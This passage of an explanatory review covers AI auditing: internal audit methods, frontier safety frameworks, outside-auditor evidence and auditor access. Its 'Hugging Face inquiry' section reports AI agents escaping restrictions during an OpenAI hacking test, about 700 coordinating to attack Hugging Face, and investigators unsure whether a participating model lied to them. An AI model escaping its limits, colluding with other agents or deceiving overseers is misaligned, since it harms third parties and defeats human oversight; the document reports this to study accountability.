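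A radiologist then reviewed all ten of the model's errors. Abnormal bones appeared repeatedly, so the team labelled all such cases in the test set. There were six, with Paget's disease or severe deformities. The model had got three of them wrong, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. It had also missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would easily see.

With only three errors in six cases, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 12% to 88%. The researchers also chose this group because the model had failed on it, so 50% may well be too high. They say the audit is meant to find possible dangers for later study, not to measure them. That seems right, and a hospital that knew about the abnormal bones could have a doctor double-check those patients. Liu and colleagues suggest further monitoring, and excluding hips with deformities if more evidence confirms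 the problem.

But it was a standard external validation, not the audit, that uncovered the model's most serious problem. When the team ran the model on 81 hip X-rays from Stanford at the same decision threshold, it caught only 75% of fractures, which the researchers say would make it clinically unusable there. A much lower threshold raised this to 97.4% but caused more false alarms. A company that ran only the audit could have missed this. The researchers planned to run a clinical trial next, so this study can't show whether the audit made any patient safer.

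In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built on SMACTR to write interview questions, a scoring rubric and a report template for reviewers from outside the development team. They tried these on a private firm's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. The trials revealed problems specific to each system. The researchers call this early evidence and say that large, long-term studies are still necessary. They were also testing their own framework, so the results support SMACTR only indirectly.

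*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) suggests what SMACTR's auditors would lose without a company's cooperation. Its researchers examined X's recommendation system from outside, with only part of the code, and listed the points where they could get no further. They say Mapping and Artifact Collection produce such a list when auditors can't question engineers or see undisclosed settings.

### Who audits, by what standard, and who can stop a launch

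Internal auditors work for the company they are judging. Raji, Smart and colleagues admit that this makes independence hard and warn that audits can become "acts of reputation management". They advise auditors to watch for their own biases and those of their employer. They also expect that a fixed procedure will make results harder to dismiss and that the documents it produces will help outside auditors.

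Watching for bias does little to protect an audit when the auditor's manager wants to launch the product. The audit documents would help more, but only if outsiders can read them, and none of the five stages requires the company to publish anything. Kim and colleagues chose outside reviewers partly to avoid this conflict of interest. The hip-fracture team published embarrassing findings about its own model, but they were academics with no outside funding for the study, so their openness is weak evidence that a company preparing a launch would do the same.

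Companies can make internal auditors more independent without outsourcing the whole job. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes "co-sourcing", in which an internal team keeps control of the audit plan and reporting while outside specialists join particular audits. The specialists bring technical knowledge and make the work look more impartial. Looking impartial carries a risk, however, because organisations may care more about being seen to have an audit than about what the auditors do. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) notes this worry from financial auditing.

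The standard is open to a similar objection, because a company that writes its own principles can write easy ones. If Company X had no privacy principle, its auditors would have less reason to object to how the photo booth stores faces. "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" acknowledges that critics find such principles vague and hard to enforce. It responds that no universal standard existed, and that declared principles at least give auditors something to hold the company to. This was reasonable in 2020, though it makes an audit's value depend on how specific the principles are. Auditing is much easier in a field like medicine, where people already agree on what a product should achieve.

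Some laws now give companies' own commitments more force. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced AI to publish their plans for managing risk, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its plan. It remains unclear what counts as a violation. Developers may also respond by promising less, since a vague plan is harder to violate.

SMACTR also leaves three decisions to the company. It has no rule for which products to audit, which the authors set aside as a separate research topic. It also has no standard for what result is good enough. The authors ask how close to equal a classifier's error rates must be across groups, and suggest that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. Finally, the company's leaders, not the auditors, make the "go/no-go" decision about launch after they receive the audit's findings.

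Liu and colleagues offer a partial remedy, borrowed from medical devices. Before deployment, everyone involved agrees on a minimum level of performance, called a hard-stop threshold. If monitoring shows the system has fallen below it, the hospital immediately stops using the system. Someone still has to choose the threshold, but they do so before they have a disappointing result to explain away.

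SMACTR is still useful as a working method despite these gaps. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), a comparison of governance frameworks, lists it among those with a defined audit process, whereas it finds that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework implies auditing without specifying how to do it. SMACTR explains well what auditors should do and which documents they should keep, but their authority still depends on their employer.

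### Internal audit at frontier AI companies

Companies developing the most capable models publish "frontier safety frameworks", which describe how they plan to prevent catastrophes such as AI-assisted biological attacks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. One criterion was whether internal auditors play a part.

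Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on it: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10%, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 25%. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework falls under the company's "independent internal audit". The reviewers could not tell whether Microsoft's auditors examine the AI risks or only check whether staff follow procedures.

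These scores measure written commitments, and a company may have internal auditors that its framework doesn't mention. The frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, so they show little about whether anyone checks an ordinary product for the kinds of bias SMACTR was designed to find. Companies also revise their frameworks, and the scores apply to the versions the reviewers read in 2025.

A company with a low score for internal audit may still have someone who can stop a launch. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they make go/no-go decisions. OpenAI scored zero for internal audit, but its board can reverse management's decisions and has a safety committee to review them. OpenAI's leaders can also act without its internal Safety Advisory Group. Across the industry, the reviewers often couldn't tell who had the final say or a veto.

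In the frameworks, companies promise outside review more often than internal audit. G42 commits to an external audit every year, and Anthropic commits to one about once a year. But Anthropic's reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether those procedures kept the risks low.

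## Outside auditors: evidence from other industries, surveys and interviews

The value of an outside review depends on who chooses the reviewers, who pays them and what they are allowed to see. To learn which arrangements work, *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health and other regulated fields, mostly in the United States. It then reviews the research on each feature of those systems.

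### Lessons from older audit systems

Public companies in the US hire their own financial auditors. Toy makers must send every toy meant for children of 12 or under to an accredited laboratory. A farm that wants to label its food organic needs a certificate from an accredited body, which works to a federal standard. Nursing homes get government inspectors, who can enter the building and read the records. (By convention these are all third-party audits, even if the company pays. In the terms used above, an auditor whom the company hires is a second party.)

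In these audit systems, wherever a company picks and pays its auditor, another body accredits the auditor. Nearly every system has a specific standard to audit against, and all of them give auditors a way to see confidential information. People who audit AI from outside usually have none of these things.

The best evidence is about who pays the auditor. In a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the factories did. The trial also assigned auditors to factories at random and had other people re-measure some of their readings, so it can't show how much the payment alone contributed. Research on car emissions tests also suggests that financial incentives affect results. Drivers tend not to return to a station that fails their car, and stations with more services to sell pass more cars that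 break the limits.

Long relationships between auditors and companies are harder to judge. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. But auditors learn how a business works over time, and a study of financial auditing found few benefits from requiring lead auditors to rotate. This knowledge could matter a lot for AI, since an auditor might need months just to understand how a large platform stores its advertising data.

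Even honest auditors can disagree. Food-safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. Organisations can also prepare for inspections. Patients at 205 English hospitals rated them cleaner during inspection periods, and an AI company could prepare in a similar way if it knew what an auditor would test and when.

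These findings only partly apply to AI. A second inspector can measure a factory's emissions again, but there is often no similar way to check whether a hiring tool is fair, so paying auditors differently might make them more honest without making their conclusions correct. The evidence for accreditation is also weaker than Raji and her co-authors suggest when they say the literature "strongly supports" it. Most of the studies they cite are about training, clear standards or state licensing, and the results on licensing are mixed. They admit that their evidence is selective and that the features may work only in combination, since access, for instance, may be of little use to an auditor who isn't independent.

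Based on this evidence, they make several proposals, including a national incident-reporting system that would collect complaints about AI products and direct auditors to products with many complaints. Complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of later inspections. But people in poorer and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets, so the AI reporting system would have to seek out reports from people who seldom complain.

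An audit oversight board would set rules for auditors and discipline those who break them. It would be modeled on the board that Congress created after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned consulting fees from the company. The board for AI audits could ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. A regulator or accreditation body could choose the auditors, or a central fund could pay them.

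The board might also vet auditors before they get access to companies' systems. Raji and colleagues want accreditation to be open to journalists, law firms and public-interest groups as well as academics, because academics may choose questions for their novelty rather than their importance to the people affected. Accredited auditors would get some legal protection, and would lose their credentials if they sold a company's information to a competitor. Auditors need this protection. New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist order, and the face-recognition company Clearview AI served subpoenas on watchdog groups.

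### What auditors say they lack

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) asked people in the field similar questions. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved or related to AI audits, conducted ten interviews, and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an AI audit.

Some 95% of respondents wanted the law to require audits, either for all AI systems (42%) or only for high-stakes ones (53%), and 82% wanted companies to be required to disclose at least the key results. But when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any documentation and four linked to results. Several said that client confidentiality prevented them from sharing this material.

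Auditors also had little power over what companies did with their findings. Sixty-five percent said that the companies they audited would not commit to fixing problems within a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that the company never made. None of the in-house auditors reported lacking access to data or technical parts of the system, but 58% of contractors and 50% of third-party auditors did. The survey reached only 16 contractors and 11 third-party auditors, so one or two different answers would have changed those percentages considerably.

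The study makes six recommendations:

1. Require the owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards.
2. Tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them.
3. Make companies disclose the main findings of audits.
4. Consider real-world harm in audits, with a standard way to report incidents.
5. Involve the people whom a system is most likely to harm.
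6. Evaluate auditors, and perhaps accredit them.

Seventy-five respondents ranked accreditation last among their regulatory priorities, although it is central to *Outsider Oversight*, published the same year. Auditors have an interest in avoiding a test of their own competence, so their dislike of accreditation is weak evidence against it. The more serious worry, which Costanza-Chock and her co-authors share, is that accreditation could become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups.

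The sample probably misses many of those groups, because the researchers looked for professional auditors and wrote to them in English. Ninety of the replies came from the United States, one each from Africa, Asia and South America, and none from Australia. People who answer a survey about audits are also likely to support audits, so the 95% figure can't be read as the view of the public or of AI companies.

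For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 AI audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. They counted as a tool anything that helps with an audit, from software to checklists. Roughly 190 of the tools help to set or manage standards, and roughly 120 measure a system's performance. Only about a dozen give outsiders controlled access to a company's models or data. About as many help people to organise once an audit has found harm, and two help to communicate the results.

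The counts are only a rough guide to what auditors need, because seventy-five of the "standards" tools are statements of principle and an auditor can write up results without special software. The interviews are more informative. One auditor from a civil society group complained that companies mostly let in "people who are willing to say nice things" about the technology. A journalist thought inside access could be "a trap", since the company controls what the auditor sees, and preferred to study a system's outputs. To do that, the journalist's team nearly always had to build its own software to collect the data, and the programs kept breaking. Others said that Reddit and Twitter had begun charging heavily for data that auditors used.

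In a companion study, *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Birhane, Raji and colleagues concluded that only some audits had led to accountability, and linked the difference to the audits' design, their methods and the institutions around them. Repeating an audit seems to help. Facebook said it would stop discriminating in job and housing advertisements, but Raji and colleagues point out that later audits showed it was still doing so.

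### How much access is enough?

Companies resist giving auditors more access because they fear losing trade secrets and exposing personal data. These fears have some basis. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people have used ordinary paid access to work out hidden features of a model, extract its training data and train imitations of it.

*Outsider Oversight* replies that every other audit system has found a way to let auditors see confidential material. NIST, for example, tested face-recognition products through an interface that protected the companies' models. The US regulator of medical devices publishes a summary of its review with the confidential parts removed. The accounting board does not publish certain defects it finds at an audit firm if the firm fixes them within a year. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to control access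 and limit publication, but not to refuse an audit altogether. This argument doesn't settle how much an auditor needs to see, which Goyal and colleagues tested directly.

They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model the auditor could inspect, how many queries it could make, and its size, which stood in for computing power.

In the first test, the auditor estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers built 1,650 simple models with gaps of different sizes. On a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1, a larger auditing network cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the network was large enough to use them. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small benefit is expected, because the gap is defined by the model's outputs.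 *Gender Shades* likewise depended more on well-chosen photographs than on the companies' code.

The second test measured whether an auditor could detect cheating. For example, an auditor might ask how a lending model treats an applicant it would reject, and the company might send back the model's answer for a similar applicant it would accept. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an auditor who saw only the final answers stayed at about 0.5, however many queries it made. Seeing the model's raw score improved detection by 0.08 on average, and seeing its internal layers added about 0.11 more. Detection therefore depended on access, although an average of roughly 0.7 still leaves many mistakes. The simulated company sent genuine internal data for the wrong applicant, and a company that forged this data might be harder to catch.

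In the third test, the auditor had to judge whether replies from four large language models were lies. It scored 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations and no access to the model's internals. With access to one internal layer, it scored 0.92 with only 100 conversations and 0.98 with 3,000. Access to deeper layers barely raised the score. But on kinds of lie the auditor had not trained on, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data.

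Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies could sometimes trade one resource for another, such as more queries instead of access to the model's internals. This seems sensible for fairness audits, provided the outputs are genuine. The second test suggests that an auditor needs deeper access to check that, so even unlimited queries may not expose a company that cheats. The first two tests used tiny models with five input features, so their numbers should not be used to set access rules for large commercial systems.

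### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents escaped their restrictions during a hacking test that OpenAI was running and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal and colleagues use the aftermath to show how little authority outside auditors have. By their account, three researchers conducted the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers worked from seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report.

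METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms most of this. Two of the three investigators were employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The report quotes OpenAI as saying that after the incident it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted [the main model] from research access."

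The report also describes more cooperation than the summary suggests. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and invited the investigators back twice, partly because they had said their data was incomplete. The investigators eventually got about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

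The limits on scope hindered the investigation more. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 joined the attack. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests. The investigators could describe in detail what the agents did, but they could not test this explanation, one of the more obvious ones, because it was out of scope.

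Their independence was imperfect too. METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also says it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read them. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

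METR has since asked for more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. This is much closer to the access that accident investigators expect in other industries. Letting investigators run every model would have required OpenAI to let outsiders use the model it had locked away.

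### Which proposals have been adopted

Mandatory audits have made the most progress, one field at a time. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring bias audits of hiring software. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms. Goyal and colleagues also list a September 2026 California law on companion chatbots and children's safety among recent laws that require audits or related assessments. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require audits of companies that build the most advanced AI.

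The New York law also requires employers to tell applicants that they use such software and to publish a summary of the audit. This puts the second and third recommendations of *Who Audits the Auditors?* into practice, though only for hiring.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but it defines these narrowly. The definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, and leaves out what a model does during an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face did not qualify. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state under SB 53, but only those that fit the same definition. The 2022 proposal would have covered complaints about AI products in general.

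The Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers obtain data from large platforms. Raji and her co-authors had criticised the draft for favouring academics over other outsiders. Companies have also begun to arrange access for outsiders themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders work inside the company. Embedded evaluators can see far more than a journalist can, but the company chooses them and is unlikely to admit many.

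*Frontier AI Auditing*, a plan that Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors published in January 2026, also relies on deep access and concentrates on safety and security at the leading companies. It sets out four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The Hugging Face inquiry would rank near the bottom of this scale. The plan is more specific than *Outsider Oversight* about how thorough an audit should be, but it would do little for people whom an ordinary hiring or benefits system has treated badly.

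Auditor independence has improved the least. The EU law bars auditors from selling related services to a platform in the year before and the year after an audit, and from auditing the same platform for more than ten years. Those rules address two of the problems Raji and colleagues identified. But platforms still choose and pay their auditors, as employers or software vendors do in New York, and neither law uses a central fund like the one in Gujarat.
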